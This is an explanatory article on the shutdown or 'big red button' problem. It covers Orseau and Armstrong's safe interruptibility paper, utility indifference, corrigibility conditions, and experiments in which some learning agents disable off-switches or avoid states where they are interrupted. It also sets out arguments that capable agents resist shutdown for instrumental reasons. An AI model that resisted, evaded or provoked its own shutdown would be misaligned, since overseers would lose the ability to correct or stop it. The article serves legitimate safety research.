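# The big red button problem and Orseau and Armstrong's "Safely Interruptible Agents"

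## Why a learning machine might resist or seek its off-switch

The big red button problem is an artificial intelligence safety problem about machines that learn from reward and that people sometimes have to stop by hand. Each stop changes how much reward the machine collects, so the machine may learn to prevent the stops or to bring them about. Laurent Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, formally defined the problem in 2016. They proved that one standard learning algorithm avoids it and that another needs only a small change to do so.

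A robot might learn by trial and error to move goods around a workshop, while a person stands by with a red button and presses it whenever the robot misbehaves, for instance by driving at a shelf. Each press halts the robot, and it receives no reward while stopped. One day it accidentally bumps the button's cable loose, so the presses have no effect and it receives more reward than usual. Its learning procedure makes any behaviour more likely if high reward followed it, so the robot starts to bump the cable more often. After enough days, it disconnects the button every morning before starting work. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) is about how to train a machine so that this does not happen.

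### Reward, policy and value

The robot's training is an example of reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the program that chooses the actions) tries things, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation is the agent's policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total of future reward, where later rewards count for less:

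r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. The value of a situation or action is the expected total of the discounted rewards that follow it. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step, the value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Now suppose the agent has an off-button, that being off yields 0 forever, and that there is a 50% chance the button will be pressed after the current step. If the agent works, it earns 1 now and has a 50% chance of carrying on, which is worth 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 in total. If it spends the current step cutting the button's wire, it earns nothing now but is certain to carry on, which is worth 9, so cutting the wire is the better choice for the agent.

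A designer who wants a task finished quickly might change the reward to −1 per step. If the task drags on, working is now worth −5.5 and cutting the wire −9. The agent could also press the button itself, which carries no penalty and is worth 0, so its best option is to get itself switched off.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this reversal. Their idealised agent knows exactly how its environment works, and they model its death as a state in which the reward is always 0. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves the best policy unchanged, but here it can change the policy because the reward for being dead stays at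 0.

A learning agent has an incentive to seek interruption if it collects more reward with the interruption than without it, and to resist if it collects less. This doesn't require a fear of death or a wish to survive, and the shutdown need not be permanent. In the 2016 paper, an interruption makes the agent temporarily follow some other behaviour, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff, before it resumes. If the operator always carries a stuck robot back to the loading bay, and work there earns a lot of reward, then getting stuck also leads to high reward.

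### The warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong give an example that involves no sabotage. A robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and fetch a box for a reward of 1. The reward for going outside is larger because the owner cares more about those boxes. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to hurry out, switch the robot off and carry it in, so the robot earns 0 for that trip.

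This example treats each trip as one choice and ignores how long it takes. Without interruptions, fetching is worth 1 and sorting 0.6, so the robot should go out. If people interrupt half the trips and an interrupted trip earns nothing, fetching is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside. The robot learns this whenever people interrupt more than 40 per cent of trips.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has already written the correct reward function for the task, under which a trip outside earns more than sorting. Without this assumption, a sensible manager might prefer a robot that stays in and sorts if rain spoils half of all trips. The operator shuts the robot down for safety, not to change its task, but the robot can't distinguish the shutdowns from other features of the warehouse, so it accurately learns the wrong task.

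Throwing away the records of interrupted trips would solve the problem in the warehouse. Only the dry trips would remain, each with a reward of 1, so the robot would go out as intended. This works because rain interrupts trips at random. But people usually press a red button when things are going badly, so the remaining records would make the robot's behavior look better than it is.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short forum post that Orseau and Armstrong cite, gives a numerical example in which an agent chooses between options A and B. Leaving the discount aside, B is worth 1/2. A is equally likely to lead to a good branch worth 2/3 or a bad branch worth 0, so it is worth 1/3 on average, and B is the better choice. If an operator interrupts every run that enters the bad branch and the programmers delete those runs, A always leads to the good branch in the remaining data.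 Its estimated value rises to 2/3, and the agent switches to A. The agent then does worse at its task and enters the interrupted branch more often. The bias persists with more data, even if the operator lets a small, constant share of the bad runs through.

### Machines that foresee the button

The robots described so far change their behaviour only after they have been interrupted. An older line of argument concerns machines that can predict how a button would affect their plans. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Interruptibility* that changing how an algorithm learns from actual interruptions does nothing about an agent that foresees one before anyone has ever switched it off.

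Steve Omohundro made the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, in a talk based on the paper "The Basic AI Drives". The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a chess-playing robot whose goal is to win games. The robot can't play when it is off, so it gives a very low score to any course of action that ends with it off, and it will act to prevent that outcome. Omohundro had little confidence in prohibitions as a way to block such behaviour. If the designers give the system a revulsion against modifying its own code, for example, the system will treat that revulsion as another obstacle to plan around, perhaps by building a second system to do the forbidden work. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (January 2016), Omohundro was still complaining that intelligent people disputed the argument, which a nine-year-old nephew could understand.

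Bostrom (2012) stated the idea in general form in *The Superintelligent Will*, and again two years later in the book *Superintelligence*. Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so we can expect many intelligent agents to pursue them whatever their goals are. Survival is one such aim, because an agent that continues to exist can do more for its goal. An agent may therefore have a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. That reason can weaken for software that can copy itself, since any copy with the same goal will serve. Bostrom also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive", because nobody has a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one helps with most of what people want from life.

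Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that the argument that an agent will resist shutdown moves from one of the agent's goals to all of them without explaining how. An agent might have the goals of winning at chess and respecting human preferences. Survival could serve the first goal, while resisting shutdown would conflict with the second. Until someone specifies the goals and their weights, the conclusion does not follow. I think this criticism is right about the sweeping version of the argument.

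This argument is weaker for a reward learner like the warehouse robot, whose designers have already put everything they care about into one number, its reward. Adding up the rewards shows whether interruptions lower the total.

### Paying the machine for its losses

If an agent resists shutdown because it would lose something, one remedy is to compensate it for the loss. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) applies this remedy to an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, with a person ready to detonate explosives that would destroy it. An AI that plans to turn on people has a strong reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong's proposal makes the AI indifferent, meaning that it gains and loses nothing if the explosives go off.

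The AI has a utility function u, a rule that assigns a number to each way the world might go. Let X be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that triggers the explosives when it comes out as 1. Armstrong leaves u alone in every world where X = 0. Where X = 1, the new utility is

u − (expected utility given X = 1) + (expected utility given X = 0),

with both expectations taken over worlds that share the same history up to X. If the AI expects 2 from an explosion and 10 otherwise, every explosion world gets a bonus of 8. Both outcomes are then worth 10 on average, and Armstrong proved that the AI's decisions before X do not depend on how likely X = 1 is.

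The method is attractive because the programmers need access to u but don't need to understand it. It removes the AI's reason to tamper with the detonator but does not otherwise make the AI better behaved. Armstrong also warned that an AI able to rewrite itself might undermine the method, for instance by raising the utility of defecting in worlds where X never happens.

### The 2015 requirements

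In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong tested the idea against a longer list of demands. The first three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The paper defines a corrigible agent as one that accepts correction from its makers. Such an agent must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also remain correctable as it changes, and any new agent it builds must be corrigible too.

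For the special case of a shutdown button they wrote down five conditions on the agent's utility function:

1. It gives the agent reason to shut down when somebody presses the button.
2. It gives no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives no reason to cause one.
4. It gives reason to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent pursues its normal goal.

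In their model, the agent acts, the programmers choose whether to press the button, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, covers normal work, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. Adding a fixed reward for shutting down fails, as the earlier sums suggest. If the reward is too low, the agent will sacrifice some utility to keep people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent has reason to get the button pressed, if necessary by deliberately doing harm to alarm its programmers.

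So they added a correction in Armstrong's style. For each first action a, the agent receives, if the button is pressed, U_S plus

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a],

where E stands for the expected value. Both branches are now worth E[U_N | no press, a]. The agent does shut down on command, and it will not sacrifice any of its normal work merely to make a press more or less likely. But two things go wrong.

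The first concerns machinery that the agent builds. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy construction equipment, and including a working stop function would lower its normal score from 100 to 99. A shutdown scores 50 on U_S with the stop function and −1,000 without it, because the cranes keep swinging. If the agent leaves the function out, the correction is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, which raises the shutdown branch to 100. If it includes the function, both branches are worth only 99, so the agent leaves it out. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however small the gain in normal score and however large the damage, because the correction fully offsets the damage.

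In the other failure, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility from just watching the toss is 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent that same 10 after tails, so it builds the arm. An agent of this kind has reason to arrange its own shutdown after any bad news, which breaks the condition against causing a press.

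Soares and colleagues suspected that computing the expectations differently might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the machinery problem, because the refund that causes it also makes the agent indifferent. They also doubted that penalties for deception or for blocking the button would work instead, because a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for methods it doesn't cover. They concluded that no known proposal met all five conditions.

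The following year, Orseau and Armstrong studied a narrower question, whether interruptions during training have a lasting effect on what an agent learns. They did not address deception or the building of new agents. In their scheme, the button temporarily overrides the agent's choice of actions without changing its rewards, so the agent appears to have decided to stop by itself.

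## The 2016 paper: definition, theorems and proofs

Orseau and Armstrong published their answer in June 2016, in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Their central idea is that an interruption should change the machine's actions without changing its environment. If it rains on the warehouse robot, the button takes over its controls and makes it turn round and drive in, instead of someone carrying it in. The robot then records the action "turn back", followed by a reward of 0. From this it can correctly learn that turning back earns nothing, and it need not learn that going out earns nothing.

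The scheme covers only actions the robot can take with its own motors. If a person picks the robot up, its position changes without the robot acting, and the learning procedure will treat that change as part of how warehouses work.

### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I looks at the history so far and returns a number from 0 to 1. It might return 1 when the operator presses the button, or when a sensor detects the edge of a cliff.
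- The cap θ (theta) is the probability that a press takes effect. It can change from step to step.
- The interruption policy is the behaviour that the button imposes, such as braking or backing away.

Write π for the agent's own policy, which the paper calls the base policy, and π_INT for the interruption policy. The agent then takes action a with probability

θ·I·π_INT(a) + (1 − θ·I)·π(a).

Suppose the robot's own policy is to drive forward, the interruption policy is to brake, and θ is 0.9. While the button is down, the robot brakes with probability 0.9 and drives forward with probability 0.1. When nobody is pressing the button, I is 0 and the robot follows its own policy.

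θ is a setting inside the agent that determines how reliably a button press works, not the chance that somebody presses the button. The operator can press as often as they like. θ has to start below 1 so that the agent can explore. If the operator stops the robot every time it reaches a certain aisle, and every press works, the robot never learns what lies beyond that aisle.

### What counts as safe

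Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that, after many interruptions, still comes to act as if there will never be another. To make this exact, take the history that the agent has produced by step t, interruptions included. From that point on, imagine that the interruptions stop, and compare two ways of continuing: the best possible policy for this environment, and the agent's own policy π. Call the difference in value

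D(t) = V_best(t) − V_π(t).

The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some schedule raises θ towards 1 while the agent's shortfall disappears. In the strong version, D(t) goes to 0 with probability 1. The weak version only requires the average of D(1), …, D(t) to go to 0.

These two standards come from Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, provided the share of steps on which it makes them approaches zero. For example, if D(t) is 1 when t is a perfect square and 0 otherwise, the agent makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps. The average of D(t) is then 0.001 and continues to fall toward zero, so the agent meets the weak standard but fails the strong one.

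### A detour around the button

An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive fails even the weak test. Orseau and Armstrong prove this using a world with two states, s₁ and s₂, and a discount factor of 0.5.

In s₁, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in s₁, while action a earns 1 and takes it to s₂. In s₂, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. The operator presses the button whenever the agent is in s₂, and the interruption forces the agent to take b.

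Without a button, the best policy is always to take a, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Now let θ be at least 0.5. Starting from s₁, the same policy earns 1 on the first step, at most 0.5 on average on the second, and at most 1 on each step after that:

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1.75.

The true figure is lower, because the operator will keep pressing the button on later visits to s₂. Taking b in s₁ forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so the agent does best by staying in s₁, where nobody ever interrupts it. It learns to avoid s₂, the only state where the button works, without disabling the button. If the interruptions stopped, this policy would still be worth 1.8, while the best policy would be worth 2. D(t) is therefore 0.2 at every step, and its average never falls.

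### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether a learning agent ends up on this detour depends on a detail of how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, estimating its value. Suppose the agent takes a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Both algorithms then move the entry part of the way towards a target:

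new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × target,

where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. They differ in the target:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ × (the highest entry in s′)
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × (the entry in s′ for the action the agent actually takes next)

Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns the value of the best behaviour, whatever the agent does while learning. Sarsa is called on-policy because it learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows.

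Suppose both tables start with the correct values for the two-state world without a button. In s₁ the entries are 2 for a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for b. In s₂ they are 2 for a and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for b. Then the operator starts pressing the button, with θ at 0.5. The agent takes a in s₁, earns 1 and arrives in s₂, where the button forces it to take b.

The highest entry in s₂ is still 2, so Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the entry for a doesn't change. The agent still prefers a, at 2 against 1.9. From the forced action it learns only that b in s₂ is worth 1, which is correct and was already in the table.

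Sarsa uses the entry for the forced action, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. On visits when the press has no effect, the target is 2. The average target is 1.75, so the entry for a falls from 2 to below the 1.9 for b. After some switching back and forth, b settles at 1.8 and a settles below 1.75, so the agent has learned to take the detour.

The proof for Q-learning uses an older result, which says that the algorithm's table converges to the optimal values as long as the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Interruptions change which actions the agent takes, but the table still converges as long as this condition holds. If the agent also experiments less and less, and otherwise picks the action with the highest entry, its own policy becomes optimal. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible in the strong sense without modification.

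For Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong show that each round of updating shrinks the distance between the learned table and the table of the interrupted policy's values by a factor of γ, apart from noise that tends to zero. In the two-state world, b has the highest value in that second table.

Their fix, Safe Sarsa, changes only the next action in the target, which it draws from the agent's own policy even if the button makes the agent do something else. In the example, the agent takes b but the update uses a, so the target is 2 again. Ordinary Sarsa would make the same update if there were no button, so the table converges to the same values whatever θ is.

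Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a shorter explanation of the Q-learning result. The equations that define Q-learning's final table depend on the rewards and on how the world responds to each action, but not on how the agent's actions are selected, so tampering with the selection can't change the solution. This extends the 2016 result to any rule that alters an agent's actions, including rules that inspect the agent's policy. Safe Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call "Virtual Sarsa", is on-policy but also ignores interruptions, so the off-policy/on-policy distinction can't be what determines whether an algorithm ignores them.

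### How soon the button becomes reliable

These theorems assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so they do not cover a robot that can fall down the stairs and break permanently. The rewards must be bounded, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, which limits how fast θ can rise.

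In a state where the operator always presses the button, the robot acts on its own with probability 1 − θ, and when it does, it experiments with some small probability ε. So its chance of trying a given action as an experiment is proportional to ε(1 − θ). If ε and 1 − θ are both 1/√n on the nth visit, the product is 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the robot is guaranteed to try the action infinitely many times. If 1 − θ were 1/n instead, the product would be 1/n^1.5, which has a finite sum, and the robot might stop trying the action after a few attempts.

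Orseau and Armstrong also allow a schedule that depends only on the time step t, such as θ = 1 − 1/log t. With natural logarithms, the agent still ignores about 14 per cent of presses after a thousand steps and 7 per cent after a million. The share falls below 1 per cent only after about 10⁴³ steps.

A reader objected in an online discussion of the paper that the agent must sometimes ignore a press to learn what would have happened after it, so nobody can trust the button as a failsafe. If θ rises too fast, the agent learns a biased picture of the world, and if it rises too slowly, the agent is dangerous. Armstrong acknowledged the tension when answering another question about θ in the same discussion. The definition asks for convergence to the best behaviour, which requires exploration and so rules out setting θ to 1, but in practice one wants the button to work, so θ should tend to 1. He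 and Orseau were still working on the problem.

The objection is correct about a button that has to work the first time, but the 7 per cent figure can be lowered, because the theorem also permits θ = 1 − c/log t for any c between 0 and 1. With c = 0.01, the agent ignores 0.07 per cent of presses after a million steps, but learns more slowly wherever people tend to press. An operator can also hold the button down, since the agent makes a fresh draw at every step. Even at 7 per cent, the chance that it ignores the button three steps in a row is about 0.04 per cent. And if training ends and the engineers freeze an optimal policy, they can set θ to 1 at once. The difficulty remains for machines that keep learning on the job, which is the case Orseau and Armstrong most wanted to solve.

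### An agent for every computable world

Q-learning's guarantee depends on the environment being small and letting the agent recover from its mistakes. Orseau and Armstrong therefore ask whether safe interruptibility is possible in the far larger class of all deterministic environments that a computer program could simulate, including those with traps the agent can't escape.

The obvious candidate is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to every computable environment. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and plans for the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI's optimality depends on which prior it starts with. AIXI can also stop exploring too early.

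*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates this with a simplified version. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this step never comes. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability it assigns to the step never coming rises to 102/103. On a scale where a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1, trying again now has a value of at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the first action. So the agent never tries again, even if the rewards of 1 would have started at step 101.

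Such an agent misses the best policy even when no operator is present. Since the 2016 definition requires convergence to the best policy, AIXI is a poor candidate for it, but this isn't evidence that AIXI would resist interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong use an agent from Lattimore and Hutter instead. It has a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments. At each point it picks the first one that fits everything it has observed and follows the best policy for that environment. Now and then it switches to a burst of random actions.

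This agent is also uncomputable. It has to be, because for any computable agent, one can write a world that computes the agent's next action and rewards only the alternatives. No agent can meet the strong standard, because it would eventually have to stop exploring, and a better reward may be reachable only through a long run of actions that look worthless.

The original agent starts a burst of exploration at step t with probability 1/t. With so little exploration, θ could rise only as fast as 1 − 1/log(log t), so the agent would still ignore 38 per cent of presses after a million steps. Armstrong (2016) included this schedule in a table in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, posted that March while "Safely Interruptible Agents" was under review. In the published version, the agent explores more often, with probability roughly 1/(2√t), which allows θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1).

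In the proof, the agent moves down the list of models only when an observation rules out its current one. No observation can rule out the true environment, so the agent can't move past it. After a finite time, the agent therefore settles on one model, possibly a wrong one.

Suppose that model is wrong, and acting on it loses more than some fixed amount on a share of steps that doesn't shrink to zero. Then some fixed-length sequence of actions would produce an observation that contradicts the model. A random burst could hit on that sequence and complete it without an interruption. The chance of this at each step shrinks over time, but slowly enough that the chances add up to infinity, so it is certain to happen eventually. The agent would then drop the model, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on it.

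The last step is to bound the share of time the bursts take up. After a million steps there have been about 1,000 bursts, none longer than about 14 steps, so they take up at most 1.4 per cent of the time. This share goes to 0 as the number of steps grows, so the agent is weakly safely interruptible.

### What the theorem does to the shutdown argument

Orseau and Armstrong offer this agent as a counterexample to Omohundro and Bostrom's worry that a superintelligent machine would resist shutdown. The agent eventually does well, on average, in any deterministic computable world, yet an operator can repeatedly force it to behave suboptimally without teaching it to prevent this. So being able to learn very well does not by itself make an agent resist interruption.

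But the agent manages this by giving up reward, because it plans as though it will always carry out its own choices. In the two-state world it would keep entering s₂ for less than 1.75 when it could have had 1.8. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, works out what will really happen to it, including being switched off. The theorem shows that a very capable learner need not plan like the chess robot, but it gives no reason to think that a machine that does plan that way would accept the button. Langlois and Everitt draw a similar lesson for ordinary algorithms: many of them stop maximising reward once somebody can alter their actions, and designers can exploit this to keep them under control.

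Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the 2016 approach works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. This omission may be hard to maintain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the guarantee applies to particular algorithms and holds only in the limit, so it is not a general property of machines in use.

The standard of success is also a problem. Because D(t) compares two continuations from the same point, an agent stuck in a trap it can't leave counts as optimal, since nothing could do better from there. Cohen and colleagues studied agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable worlds, including random ones. They proved that, unless some course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, such an agent has to keep trying everything, and with probability 1 it ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated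 that it can no longer destroy itself. The theorem covers any event, so the agent will also cut its button's wire at some point, unless it loses the chance. It would do this as an experiment, without having learned to prefer a cut wire.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, avoid this by taking exploration away from the agent. Their universal agent hands control to a trusted mentor at random moments and whenever its own predicted value falls below a threshold, so no operator has to notice the danger. They prove that the agent learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps, and they bound how fast it does so. They also prove that its reward-maximising part never sets off certain simple kinds of event before a mentor has done so.

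### Limits that Orseau and Armstrong state

The scheme assumes that the reward function is correct. If it isn't, safe interruptibility works against the designers. A robot whose reward favours driving at shelves will stop when somebody presses the button, but it won't learn from the press to avoid shelves. The designers have to change the reward to change what the robot learns.

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every algorithm can be repaired as easily as Sarsa. They singled out policy search, which adjusts the policy directly towards higher total reward. Langlois and Everitt later trained an agent with one such method, an evolution strategy, in a small grid world, and it learned to disable its off-switch. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether θ can rise faster without losing the convergence guarantees.

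Scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. Suppose the operators shut the robot down for an hour every night at 2 a.m. They don't want it to resist, but they want it to prepare by putting down whatever it is carrying and getting out of the doorway. A robot that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again has no reason to prepare.

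## Press coverage and experimental tests from 2016 onward

Newspapers and technology sites covered the paper in early June 2016, before Orseau and Armstrong had presented it in New York. Most reported that Google was building an off-switch. In *Don't panic*, TechRadar described a "kill switch" for dangerous AI that would stop a robot army marching on the world's capitals. Newsweek suggested that the methods might one day save humanity from an AI apocalypse.

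Some articles were more careful than their headlines. Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* also reported the results for Q-learning and Sarsa. Myers's article for the World Economic Forum, *Now scientists are building a 'kill switch' for Artificial Intelligence*, correctly explained that a machine may learn to avoid interruptions that reduce its reward.

Outside experts mostly discussed whether a switch was a good idea. In TechCentral.ie's *Google DeepMind's kill switch research may ease AI fears* (2016), the industry analyst Jeff Kagan called the research well timed, although nobody yet had to worry about AI taking over. The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* repeated comments to the BBC by Noel Sharkey, an AI expert at the University of Sheffield. Sharkey would have preferred a program that detects when it is going wrong and stops itself,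 and gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had started using racist and sexist language. Orseau and Armstrong's paper addresses a different problem, in which a person or a sensor has already signalled that the machine should stop.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called the press description misleading. They wrote that installing a kill switch is easy and that the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) assume that the button works. Newsweek described a framework that keeps machines from ignoring turn-off commands, but Orseau and Armstrong's agent has to ignore some presses while it learns. Orseau and Armstrong partly invited the misreading by using the phrase "big red button" in their abstract. Engineers do also build ordinary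 kill switches, such as one described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work.

The Future of Humanity Institute's announcement presents the research as a tool for training. In one example, a Mars rover trains on Earth, where engineers shut it down whenever it goes out of bounds, return it to its starting point and restart it. They may not be able to do this on Mars, so the rover shouldn't learn to take these shutdowns into account. Another example is a delivery vehicle that its owners don't fully trust. It shouldn't learn to behave differently when somebody is watching.

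The rover is a better illustration of the paper's purpose than of its theorems. The 2016 scheme would apply if the rover drove itself back under the engineers' control, but not if they carried it back. In the Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), Armstrong also connected the work to the larger aim of changing an agent's values without the agent resisting. The theorems don't cover this, because they assume that the reward is already correct.

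### A cart and a corridor

An early experiment used cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Richard Möhn's *Questions on the (Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning* compared an ordinary version with one that interrupted the learner whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 unit to the right. Each algorithm trained from scratch at least 156 times in each version, and each training run consisted of 200 attempts of up to 500 steps.

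With interruptions, the cart's mean position was −0.116 under Sarsa and −0.160 under Q-learning. Without them, it was −0.056 and −0.074, excluding the cart's positions after it crossed the line. So under both algorithms the cart stayed further from the line on average when crossing it led to an interruption, but the shift was less than 0.1, and the standard deviation of the cart's position was between 0.37 and 0.49.

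Möhn withdrew the firm conclusions drawn from an earlier version of the experiment. The numbers had varied considerably between runs, and Armstrong and Patrick LaVictoire had pointed out flaws in the method. In that version, the program always chose the same action when two were tied, which by itself made the cart's movements lopsided. The second version used ten times as much data, and Möhn reported having more questions than answers afterward.

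Neither version tested the 2016 theorem, because the interruption ended the attempt instead of overriding the cart's action. A cart that crosses the line at step 100 loses the reward for up to 400 more steps. Moving right ends the attempt in this setup, so Q-learning ought to learn that it does. Möhn also kept the rate of random exploration fixed, although the theorem requires it to fall, and suggested rerunning the test with the paper's own scheme.

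The next test came from DeepMind. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which Orseau co-wrote, introduced a set of small worlds on grids of at most ten by ten cells, each designed to test for one kind of unsafe behaviour. Fortune covered DeepMind's game-based safety research that December in Meyer's *Alphabet's DeepMind Is Using Games to Discover If Artificial Intelligence Can Break Free* (2017).

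In the off-switch world, the agent must walk through a narrow warehouse corridor to a goal. One cell in the corridor has a 50 per cent chance of interrupting it, and an interrupted agent stays in that cell until the episode ends. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button that disables the interruption, but the button is out of its way. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

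If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour to the button adds 4, an agent that leaves the button alone scores 40 half the time and −100 the other half, or −30 on average. An agent that presses it always scores 36, so the reward strongly favours pressing the button. Leike and colleagues also kept a safety score, hidden from the agent, that counts only the episodes without an interruption. On that score, leaving the button alone earns 40 and pressing it earns 36.

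They trained two algorithms that use neural networks instead of tables: A2C, which is on-policy, and Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning. They trained each for a million steps from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts for Q-learning, though the theorem covers only Q-learning with tables.

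Rainbow did so only after a small change to its code. The interruption mechanism might move the agent "up", into a wall, when the agent had chosen "left", and Rainbow had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that going left in the corridor often gets it stuck, and pressing the button would have seemed useful. The Q-learning guarantee depends on recording the action actually taken, which an engineer could easily get wrong.

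### A virtual world and a second driver

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, proposed a button that switches the robot's software from its real sensors and motors to a simulation of the same place. The software keeps working and collecting reward there while a person can steer the real robot to safety. In a small grid world with an ordinary button, a Q-learning agent learned to disable the button and scored 9,945 out of a possible 9,967. With the virtual world, it never disabled the button and recorded the full 9,967, although the real robot had spent 263 steps away from its work. After each interruption, a non-learning copy of the agent has to bring the robot back to work before the learning agent reconnects. When Riedl and Harrison omitted this stage and moved the button closer, in a version where idle steps carried no penalty, the agent disabled the button every time. They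 offer no proof that the method always works, and it fails if the agent can tell the simulation from the real world or alter its own wiring.

El Mhamdi and colleagues studied groups of learners in which one agent can learn from another's interruptions. In their example, Adam's self-driving car is in front of Bob's on a narrow road. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to tailgate, and Adam is then afraid to brake even when the road is snowy. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that interruptions don't bias Q-learning updates if every agent sees what all the others do. If each agent sees only its own actions, the guarantee fails, because interrupting one agent changes the reward another gets for the same action. Their fix tells every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted,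 and drops the steps with interruptions from the data.

In the earlier example with options A and B, deleting data caused a bias because the operator chose which runs to delete based on their outcomes. Here, the decision to override comes before the outcome of the step, so dropping the step doesn't change how likely each outcome looks.

### Modified actions

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between algorithms to off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt showed that this is the wrong dividing line, with a model that they named the modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible situations, the actions, the probability that each action leads to each next situation, the rewards and the discount factor. It assumes that the agent carries out whatever action its policy picks. Langlois and Everitt add a rule,

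P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that the agent actually takes action a in situation s when its policy is π. For a button whose use depends only on the present situation, the 2016 interruption scheme is a special case of this rule. The rule can also describe a worn motor, a ban on certain actions, or a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act.

The outcome depends on the objective, which is the condition that an algorithm's final policy has to satisfy. The usual objectives all lead to an optimal policy when there are no modifications, but they can lead to different policies when there are.

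An evolution strategy tries out whole policies and moves towards those that collected more reward. Its objective is the reward a policy earns with all modifications to its actions included, so it will disable a switch if doing so increases that reward. The objectives of Q-learning and Safe Sarsa leave the modifications out. Ordinary Sarsa is in between. The values in its table reflect what will actually happen from the next step on, but it picks its current action as if that action won't be modified. It will therefore avoid places where people interrupt it, but it won't change its current choice to get round a rule that modifies that choice.

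Safe Sarsa, ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy are all on-policy, and yet they respond to modifications in three different ways.

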